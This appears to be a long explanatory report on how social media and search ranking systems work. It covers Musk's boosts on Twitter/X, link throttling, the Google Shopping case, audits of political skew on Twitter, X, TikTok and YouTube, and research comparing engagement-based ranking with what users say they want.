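On the call about the code, Musk said that Twitter should not be "pay to play", because payment conflicts with quality. He also wanted Twitter to recommend only verified accounts and accounts the user already followed. Verification cost seven dollars a month. The justification was that one person with a computer can create 100,000 fake accounts, and that requiring a phone number and a credit card makes this 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive. This is a reasonable argument for checking who people are, but a weaker one for charging them every month, which also brings in revenue. The rule treated all subscribers alike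 and predictably disadvantaged real people who couldn't or wouldn't pay.

Unverified accounts may not have lost much reach. Efstratiou and colleagues found no difference in reach between them and subscribers in February 2023, after allowing for things like the tone of their posts and attention from Musk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the code. The researchers counted how many people saw an account at all, so they would have missed a boost that showed the same people more of a subscriber's posts. Twitter's multipliers in February may also have differed from those it published at the end of March.

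### Links to rivals and news sites

On 15 August 2023, the Washington Post reported that X was making people wait about five seconds after they clicked on links to certain sites. These included the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack, all of which Musk had criticised. Fortune reported that the delays seemed to disappear after the article came out.

A month later, The Markup (2023), an American investigative newsroom, found that some of the delays remained. Links on the platform pass through X's own shortening service, so the reporters timed how long the service took to redirect requests to the full address. They tested 20 sites that they suspected X was slowing, plus a randomly chosen control group, every hour for four days from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took an average of 2,544 milliseconds, against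 39 for the control group. The same links loaded quickly through Bitly, a rival shortening service, so the sites themselves were not slow.

X did not respond to The Markup's questions. The measurement leaves little doubt about the delay, but the motive has to be inferred from which sites were affected. The inference is strong, since a technical fault would be unlikely to affect four competitors at every hour and spare the control group. The loss of readers is less certain. The Markup cites a 2017 Google study in which the probability of leaving a page rose by 32% when loading time went from one second to three, but nobody outside X knows how many people gave up on these links.

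X also seems to penalise links in general. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, studied view counts for over 40 million posts, adjusted for each author's popularity. Posts linking to other websites got about an eighth of the typical visibility of other posts in discussions of the war in Ukraine, and about a quarter in discussions of the 2024 US election. The political leaning and reliability of the linked site made no difference.

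Musk said in October 2023 that links get less attention because the algorithm tries to maximise time spent on X. This rule applies to all links, unlike the delay for four competitors, but news publishers are bound to do badly under it because they rely on posting links. Efstratiou and colleagues studied people's feeds and found that accounts that posted many links lost exposure in the ranked feed. The Associated Press, the New York Times and Reuters were among the accounts that lost the most.

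### Google's shopping service

Google's general ranking rules pushed price-comparison sites so far down that even the best-placed rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results. Google did not apply those rules to its own comparison service, which it displayed prominently at or near the top. The European Commission reached these findings in June 2017, in the case that began with Foundem's complaint, drawing on internal documents, experiments and the results of about 1.7 billion searches.

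The Commission found that traffic to certain rivals had dropped suddenly, by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. Google replied that shoppers prefer links that take them straight to products, and that it had designed the display to help them. Many shoppers may have preferred such links, but that doesn't explain why Google's service should be exempt from rules meant to identify useful sites. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024. This case has the most complete record of any here because the Commission could demand documents and data that outside researchers never see.

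### Complaints from right and left

Conservatives have complained for years that platforms suppress them. In May 2016, Gizmodo reported that workers who chose stories for Facebook's "Trending" box had kept out news popular with conservatives. Its main source was a conservative former worker who had kept notes of omitted topics. Other former workers denied this. Facebook investigated and found no evidence of systematic bias. It said workers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates, but it could not rule out isolated misconduct.

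The investigation was not independent, and equal approval rates would not reveal bias in which topics reached the workers. A likelier source of skew was Facebook's guidelines, under which workers judged a story's importance partly by whether it led the news on a short list of large outlets. The list included Fox News, but a story covered only by smaller conservative sites was at a disadvantage. Facebook dropped the list, and that August it replaced the people who wrote the descriptions with a more automated system. Within days, the box was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

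After buying Twitter in 2022, Musk gave journalists access to internal records, known as the "Twitter Files", and claimed that the records suggested bias against conservatives. They included a "Do Not Amplify" setting on the account of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. CSMaP found a setting of that name in Twitter's 2023 code, but not in its public policies. This is good evidence that Twitter had an undisclosed tool for limiting accounts' reach. Proving political bias would require a list of everyone Twitter used it on and what they had done, but the journalists published only selected examples. The US Federal Trade Commission later opened an inquiry into alleged censorship of conservatives.

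Meta's reduction of political content drew objections from progressives. In February 2021, Facebook began showing less political content to some users, and Zuckerberg said that people did not want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that views of content from reputable news publishers had fallen more than views of content from less trusted ones. In 2024, Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts people did not follow, unless users changed a setting. Meta's definition of "political" included social topics, and more than 200 creators, many of them progressive, signed a letter of protest.

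Meta began to reverse the policy in January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office. Zuckerberg said people wanted to see this content again, and described the recent election as a cultural turning point. Users' wishes may have changed, but Meta also had a new administration to deal with. The company's announcements show that it made both decisions but are weak evidence of why.

TikTok's American business also came under new owners in January 2026, though Masnick, Bode and colleagues note in *tiktok ban* that ByteDance, its Chinese parent, kept 19.9% and that users kept the same app. Within days, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of Trump. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. The claim of suppression is still only an allegation, but it could be tested by comparing political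 and cooking videos from the same accounts, since a power failure should have affected both equally.

In 2025, French prosecutors began investigating whether X had manipulated its algorithm, after complaints that included one from a centrist member of parliament. X called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over its ranking code. In February 2026, the prosecutors searched its Paris office. A search can turn up the kind of internal messages that outside researchers lacked when they tried to explain Musk's view counts, though it is not a finding of guilt.

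## Do ranking systems favour one political side?

The main audits of Twitter, X and TikTok found that ranking gave the political right more exposure than the left. In the United States, audits found that YouTube's recommendations and Google's news results leaned left. Some of these findings depend on how the researchers counted, and none shows that a company meant to help one side.

### How researchers measure a skew

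In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. They don't need the platform's help, and they control everything the accounts do. If two accounts differ only in the videos they watched on their first day, any later difference between their feeds probably comes from those videos. But the accounts don't behave like people, who would skip videos they hate, while a bot might watch every video for ten seconds. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that platforms may also recognise the bots and treat them differently. The results can also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and often held only for a short time.

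Other researchers ask real users to donate their data, either by installing a browser add-on or by handing over their viewing history. This captures real behaviour, but the volunteers may not be typical users. An expert quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* thought that only auditing enthusiasts would install such an add-on. Donated data also mix the platform's choices with the user's. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that the Washington Post analysed donated TikTok histories before the 2024 US election and found that men were 12.5% more likely to see videos about Trump. TikTok may have treated men and women differently, or men may have watched more of those videos to the end.

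A platform can separate the two by randomly assigning its users to different feeds. It also knows enough about its users to draw a representative sample, which outsiders can't do. But the company decides which experiments to run and whether to publish the results. Outsiders can sometimes approximate this kind of experiment by asking users to switch feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did in a field experiment on X.

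### One feed, two conclusions

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested how much an audit's design can change its conclusion. They trained a model to predict likes and reposts from donated Twitter data, and used it to simulate the feeds of 6,363 French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. They compared each ranked feed with a chronological one. Because they had built the ranking themselves, they knew that it only predicted likes and reposts.

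Bouchaud and Ramaciotti split users by political leaning and found that the ranking mostly favoured each user's own side. Users on the far left saw 42% more posts by Communist members of parliament, and 31% fewer by members of the centrist party LREM, in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Across all users, the ranking seemed to favour the right, with posts by far-right members appearing about 70% more often in ranked feeds.

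A ranking system can give one political side more views overall while treating users on both sides in exactly the same way. Suppose 60 of a platform's users are on the right and 40 are on the left. In a chronological feed, each user sees ten posts from each side. Ranking then gives everyone 15 posts from their own side and five from the other. Views of right-wing posts rise from 1,000 to 1,100, and views of left-wing posts fall from 1,000 to 900.

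As an exception in the simulation, users on the far left saw more posts from some far-right members, apparently because both were hostile to elites. An audit that places everyone on a single left-right scale could not explain this.

Whether ranking appeared to suppress or promote a party also depended on whether one counted people or views. Ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw at least one post from LFI, a far-left party, by about 10%. But it increased far-left users' total views of LFI's posts by 34%, because those who did see them saw them more often.

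Sock puppets can mislead in a similar way if they follow too few accounts. In the simulation, users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts saw posts with a median age of 2.8 hours in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours in the ranked one. When the number of accounts followed varied realistically, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit whose puppets follow few accounts would therefore greatly underestimate how much older the posts in a ranked feed are. Three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, but the puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

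Twitter's real system used many more signals and showed posts from accounts users didn't follow, so the simulation can't establish which way Twitter leaned. It does show that "ranking favours the right" can describe a feed with no preference for the right.

### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed. By 2020, this control group included nearly two million daily users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

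They collected posts from the accounts of 3,634 national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. For each party, they measured the share of users in each group who saw at least one of its posts. An amplification of 0% means the party reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means it reached twice as large a share of the ranked group as of the other group.

Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries it helped the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same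 country.

When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they no longer found a link between party and change in reach. Some politicians' reach rose by as much as 400%, while others' fell.

Ranking can increase one party's audience more than another's, even when it increases every politician's audience equally, because some politicians' audiences overlap more than others. Suppose each of two parties has two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people in chronological feeds, with no overlap. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience to 200. If 100 people now see both of the first party's politicians, that party's total audience rises from 200 to 300, a gain of 50%. If nobody sees both of the second party's politicians, its audience rises from 200 to 400, a gain of 100%. The individual figures are relevant when a politician complains of unfair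 treatment, and the party figures when the concern is how many voters hear from each party.

The experiment had some weaknesses. People with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared, which probably made the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing. The researchers did not split users by their politics, so the result could partly come from ranking that favours each user's own side, as in the French simulation. But the random assignment makes this the best evidence on whether ranking changed parties' reach. Twitter also published a result that was unflattering to itself, which makes the study more credible.

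### X during the 2024 election

Nobody outside X can repeat that experiment. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) instead created 120 X accounts and collected more than nine million posts from their feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning sources, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody.

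X showed the partisan accounts more content from their own side and less from the other. The feeds of accounts that followed nobody leaned to the right, which is more revealing because those accounts had given X no political preference to learn from. Efstratiou and colleagues summarise the study as finding that right-leaning accounts gained most when X showed users posts from strangers. They also cite a separate study of Twitter that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors.

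A new account that follows nobody has no chronological feed to compare with, so its feed shows what X offers newcomers but not how much ranking changed the posts they see. If right-leaning posts were the most popular on X in autumn 2024, a list of the most popular posts would also have leaned right. Musk was also campaigning for Trump from the platform's most followed account. Recounting the feeds without Musk's posts would show how much of the lean came from him.

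The other 90 accounts followed only news outlets, politicians and political organisations. This kept sport and celebrities from confusing the results, but hardly anyone uses X that way. Someone who follows two senators and 300 football accounts might get a very different selection of political posts.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok suits sock puppets better, because its feed depends little on whom an account follows. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest political audit of that feed. Each week from late April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. After a day's rest, the accounts spent six days watching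 whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers then reset the phones.

Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough to use, and these produced more than 280,000 recommendations. The rest failed because phones lost their connection or TikTok suspended the accounts. Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, labelling whether each was political and which party it praised or attacked.

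On TikTok, accounts trained on Republican videos saw about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos saw favouring theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more material favouring the other side than the Republican accounts did. Both figures compare the two groups of accounts, so they don't mean that TikTok showed everyone 11.5% more Republican videos than Democratic ones.

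They also make sense only as percentage points, as the breakdown of opposing material shows:

| | Attacks on the account's own party | Praise for the other party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts trained on Democratic videos | 14.2% | 2.9% | 17.1% |
| Accounts trained on Republican videos | 5.8% | 2.3% | 8.1% |

The Democratic accounts' total is more than double the Republican accounts', a gap of nine points. Nearly all of the gap came from videos attacking Democrats, particularly over immigration, crime and foreign policy, and hardly any came from praise for the other party. A user with a Democratic account would see few cheerful Trump videos but many complaints about Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. An August 2026 headline, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), suggests that hostile posts may matter on X too.

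TikTok could fairly object that the bots were not much like its users. A Democrat who disliked a video attacking Harris could swipe past it, and TikTok would then recommend fewer like it. The bots never gave that feedback, because they watched each recommended video for up to ten seconds, whatever it was about. The accounts were also only a week old, so the audit measures what TikTok recommends to new accounts. A skew in the first week might shrink or grow over a year.

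The training videos are a more serious problem. The researchers matched the two parties' channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to people in public office, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators. People who follow a senator may have different habits from people who follow a commentator, even when they vote the same way. If TikTok groups users by those habits, the two sets of bots differed in more than party. The Republican training set also contained somewhat more attacks, although the difference was not statistically significant. Repeating the experiment with officeholders on both sides, and then with commentators on both sides, would show how much this mattered.

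Ibrahim's team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more videos from their own side than a year earlier. This fits the audit but supports it only weakly, because Republicans had just won an election, and people who watch more of their own side's videos would report this even on an even-handed platform.

### The conservative complaint

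The audits of Twitter and TikTok don't settle the complaint that platforms suppress conservatives. Twitter removed or hid rule-breaking posts in both of the feeds that Huszár and colleagues compared. If it had unfairly removed a conservative's posts, they would have been missing from both feeds, and the comparison would not have detected the removal. Their result does count against the narrower complaint that Twitter's ranking in 2020 held back mainstream conservative parties as a whole.

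The evidence for the complaint is stronger on YouTube. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that Ibrahim's team had previously audited YouTube with similar methods and found that its political recommendations in the United States leaned left. Anyone who accepts the team's TikTok result should take this one equally seriously. It also has many of the same weaknesses, since bots that follow recommendations behave differently from people who search for videos and subscribe to channels.

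*Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019) audited Top Stories, the box of news links in Google's search results. Left-leaning sources supplied 62.4% of the links that appeared, and right-leaning sources supplied 11.3%.

Trielli and Diakopoulos found that Google's selection of news articles leaned left, but only slightly more than a broader collection of published news. The supply of articles therefore explains most of the imbalance, since even a random selection would lean left if left-leaning outlets published most of the news. This doesn't make Google's rule neutral, because Google could have chosen to give each outlet one place.

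Complaints about removals and suspensions need a similar comparison. Suppose a platform suspends 4% of conservative accounts and 1% of progressive ones. This would be unfair if both groups broke the rules equally often, but not if conservatives broke them four times as often. A list of suspended conservatives therefore can't show whether the company enforces its rules evenly. Even enforcement can also favour one side if the rules cover one side's typical offences and ignore the other's. A convincing test would start with posts that people from both parties agree are harmful, and check whether the company removes them at the same rate whoever wrote them.

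### What could explain a skew

Some skews may come from the labels that researchers use. Huszár and colleagues also studied about 100 million posts linking to American news articles, and sorted the outlets using two independent sets of ratings. Under AllSides' ratings, ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones, and the right marginally over the left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, strongly left-wing outlets gained noticeably less from ranking than most other groups, and the rest were fairly close together. The two organisations largely agreed about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes rated many left-leaning outlets as more neutral than AllSides did. Differences in labelling can't explain the gap between legislators in Canada or Britain, because their parties are known.

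Labelling is difficult on TikTok too. In an earlier version of their paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) found that "#trump" was among the hashtags that Democratic channels used most. A researcher who sorted videos by hashtag would have put many attacks on Trump in the wrong group. Transcripts are better, but only 23% of the videos had one, and a transcript leaves out anything a creator conveys with a picture or a sarcastic tone.

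Differences in the supply of partisan material are harder to rule out as an explanation for TikTok than for Google. The earlier version's count of 75 Republican channels and 56 Democratic ones doesn't show that TikTok had more Republican material to recommend, because the researchers found these channels through the videos in their own audit, and a skewed feed would have skewed the count. Among the 50 largest channels on each side, the Democratic ones had posted far more videos, about 84,000 against 49,000. Researchers would need a random sample of everything posted on TikTok to settle the question.

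Ranking for engagement could also produce an unintended political skew. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently got more engagement. If attacks on Democrats got the most engagement, a feed ranked only by engagement would spread them.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The real skew was larger than the models predicted. Democratic videos did better on most individual measures. Even on the combination of measures that most favoured Republicans, the gap in engagement would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the recommendations.

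Those public engagement figures are partly a result of earlier recommendations, because a video that TikTok promotes collects more plays and likes. If TikTok had been boosting Republican videos, some of the boost would have shown up in these figures, and the models would have underestimated the unexplained skew. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't see how long people watched each video, which TikTok relies on heavily. People may watch an attack to the end without liking it or commenting. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that differences in how people engage with the content can't explain the skew, but the paper rules out only the kinds of engagement that outsiders can observe.

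The remaining explanation, the owner's intent, is unlikely to apply generally, because Twitter's ranking already helped right-wing parties in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company and while conservatives were accusing its managers of favouring the left. Intent is more plausible for X in 2024, because Twitter had boosted Musk's own posts in 2023. But boosting one account is different from boosting a party, and the audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara can't show whether the 2024 results came from a new political rule or the old tendency.

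TikTok also had a possible motive to favour Trump, because Congress had passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese parent sold it, and Trump had come out against a ban. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the skew as fairly stable over the 27 weeks. This makes it less likely that TikTok suddenly changed its algorithm during the campaign, for example when Trump joined in June. It could still have made a change before the audit began. The researchers say they can't tell whether the cause was deliberate design, the available videos or an interaction between the two.

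Using more bots in a sock-puppet audit would not show whether TikTok's engineers planned the gap in its recommendations. The audit records only the ranking system's output, which would have looked the same either way. Answering the question would require the company's internal records.

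## Does ranking by engagement show people what they say they want?

Platforms treat what people do as evidence of what they want. If someone often replies to posts about cycling, the platform assumes they want more of those posts. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and what people say they want when asked *stated preferences*. They have usually trusted behaviour more, because survey answers may not predict what people do and people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

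Engagement is a poor guide to what people want to see when they react to a post for reasons other than wanting more like it. In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described platforms treating engagement as interest even when they were worried, disagreed or were trying to support somebody. Someone who replies to a friend's sad post to comfort them may then see more sad posts. Interviews can't confirm how the software treated any particular comment, but a formula that counts replies wouldn't distinguish comfort from enthusiasm. Engagement can also be misleading when people act on impulse.

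### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be a safer guess. The host means well, and the researchers likewise assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, to show that misreading behaviour can do harm even without a profit motive.

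Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets value from posts until it has had enough. The impulsive self only reacts to the latest post. If that post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather leave. The researchers call this quality of content *moreishness*. They judge a session by what the reflective self gets out of it:

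average benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of a post and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, q is the chance that the reflective self still wants more, and p is the chance that the impulsive self continues regardless. The first part of the formula covers the posts the user wanted, and the second subtracts the time spent on posts after the user had had enough. In the model, the platform can see only the average number of posts viewed, which is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

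Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so each wanted post is worth half a point more than the alternative. An engineer tries two changes to the feed:

| Feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

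Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 posts to 14, so the engineer has no reason to prefer one, even though one helps the user and the other removes most of the user's benefit. If the engineer makes the feed even more moreish, sessions will grow to 15 posts and the benefit will fall to zero. Any further increase makes the user stop opening the app. The engineer would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, much as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

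The main result is that when the feed that maximises engagement is not the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable posts. An example of the second problem is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

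A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming. This method takes far fewer survey responses than using surveys to rank every post.

The model shows what can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones. Somebody who enjoys an hour of silly videos after work might disagree, so a designer who adopts the model is also taking a position on which of a person's wishes should count.

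### How Twitter's users rated their feeds

Milli and colleagues directly tested the gap between engagement and stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, the study that also captured the boost to Musk's posts. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 American users' ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants went through these tweets in random order, describing the emotions each one expressed and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

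The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations, which measure how much the answers for tweets in the chronological feeds varied. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate.

| Ranked feed compared with the chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
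| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feeds, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. People's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference, since the chronological feeds came from the accounts they had chosen.

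Users liked the ranked selection slightly better overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues warn about this combination of more time and almost no improvement in ratings, although it doesn't prove that anyone regretted the extra time.

The researchers expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed people return to a platform that makes them feel good. Readers did feel happier (by 0.12), but they also felt angrier (by 0.27), sadder and more anxious. People might keep returning to a feed that strengthens every emotion, even if it isn't pleasant.

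The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to assess tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The month was unusual because Musk's posts appeared in so many ranked feeds. Some of the dissatisfaction with political tweets could have been dissatisfaction with Musk, which the researchers could check by leaving his tweets out.

### What happens when stated preferences decide

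Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten with the most points. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the parties than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the user's own side, such as Republicans' insults about Democrats in a Democrat's feed, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side.

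It may matter that the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from the other side, but those tweets may have included few of them. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from could look for them.

Research on Facebook found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement-based ranking showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. Favouring one's own race may be mostly a reflex that people would disown on reflection, whereas many people favour their own party on purpose. If so, asking people what they want would correct racial bias but preserve partisan bias.

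When a user wanted several tweets equally, the researchers also tried choosing those without hostility towards the other side instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side than Twitter's feed had. Because the tweets were tied, users' feeds were no worse by their own ratings. But the users had not asked for this rule. The researchers chose it because they thought less hostility was better, so a feed based on stated preferences can still reflect its designers' values.

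### Comparing feeds with people's values

Wanting to see a post is different from sharing the values it expresses. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A browser extension collected the users' For You feeds and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post by a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

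The researchers compared the order in which people ranked the values with the order in the feeds, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.302 on average, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their values. The values that X's ranking amplified scored −0.150, a weak negative correlation, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values that people cared less about.

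The pattern was stronger among Democrats. The researchers also compared people's values with those of the posts they reacted to in the following 24 hours:

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by X's ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
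| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

X's ranking gave the largest boosts to posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. It held back posts that expressed caring or concern for nature. Conservatives tend to rate tradition and security more highly than progressives do, which may account for part of the difference between the parties. Users did not fully notice the mismatch between the feed and their own values. When asked which values X amplified, conservatives and progressives both described a feed closer to their own values than the real one.

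This is weaker evidence than Milli's about whether people want the posts they get, because people may want posts that don't match their values. Somebody who cares about nature may want to read about a surge in cheap plastic, and somebody with little respect for tradition may still enjoy reading about a coronation. The analysis also covers only posts from followed accounts, so it can't show whether posts from strangers, which make up much of the For You feed, match users' values better or worse.

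In this observational study, the researchers did not change anyone's feed, so they could measure the mismatch but not establish its cause. They suspect that replies cause it.

### From an angry reply to more of the same

Suppose a user who wants generous asylum rules sees a post calling for mass deportations and writes an angry reply. The ranking model's estimate of the chance that the user will reply to the next such post then rises from 1% to 3%. At Twitter's 2023 reply weight of 13.5, that increase adds 0.27 to the next post's score. Likes had a weight of 0.5, so the chance of a like would have to rise by 54 percentage points to add as much. The next deportation post therefore moves above posts the user would have enjoyed more. The user sees it and replies again, which raises the model's estimate further.

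The user can break this loop by ignoring the posts or marking them "not interested". Marking a post "not interested" lowers its ranking far more than a reply raises it. But people in an argument may not think to do either. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a desire for more.

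The same article goes too far when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts clearly matched people's values and made up the great majority of interactions, while replies made up only 6.8%. The loop can work only if the ranking weights replies very heavily, as Twitter's did in 2023.

The direct evidence on replies is limited. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies recorded from 149 people, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, and these were divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the party difference might instead arise because X carries more right-wing posts or because Democrats are more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

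X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, offered stronger support in response to the study. Bier wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. This was an awkward admission, and Bier had access to internal data that the researchers lacked.

Bier also said that this was "no longer true". In July 2026, X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quotes his explanation from that month that the ranking had been missing data on which users follow each other, which made replies feel "more like a battleground" with strangers.

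The weights that X published in August show how such a change could work. They raise the weight on replies between mutual followers from 5 to 20. A 1% chance of a reply now adds 0.20 to the score of a friend's post, while a stranger's post needs a 4% chance to gain as much. An angry reply to a stranger still leads the model to show similar posts, but those posts now compete with higher-scoring posts from friends. Replies between friends get the same weight whether they are hostile or friendly.

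Bier did not define ragebait or publish any figures, so outsiders can't verify the tenfold drop. For *Twitter Thoughts For You*, written around the time of the change, the blogger thezvi counted the first 300 items in one For You feed and found that the share from followed accounts had risen from 27% to 37%. This is consistent with a boost for friends, but it doesn't measure anger. In August, Bonk described a feed that was still full of right-leaning trolls. Each report covers only one person's feed. Repeating the 2024 study under the new weights would be a much better test, particularly if X randomly kept some users on the old ones.

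### The defence of engagement

People keep using ranked feeds although they could leave. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X, switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement, according to Science Media Centre's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Even the crisps model gives some support to the argument that people stay because they benefit. In that model, people avoid any feed that does them more harm than good, so those who return must benefit overall. But the benefit could be anywhere from nearly nothing to the most that any feed could provide. The model also assumes that people can judge in advance how much a visit will benefit them.

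Polls avoid this problem by asking people directly. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. This is good evidence for the defence of engagement ranking, because it is a stated preference. If ranked feeds kept people using them only by exploiting their impulses, the heaviest users should be the most eager to get rid of them.

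The difference between heavy and light users has other possible explanations. People may become heavy users because they like ranked feeds, or cut down because they dislike them. Age could also explain some of the difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If young people also use social media more, heavy users would favor ranked feeds more than light users do partly because they are younger.

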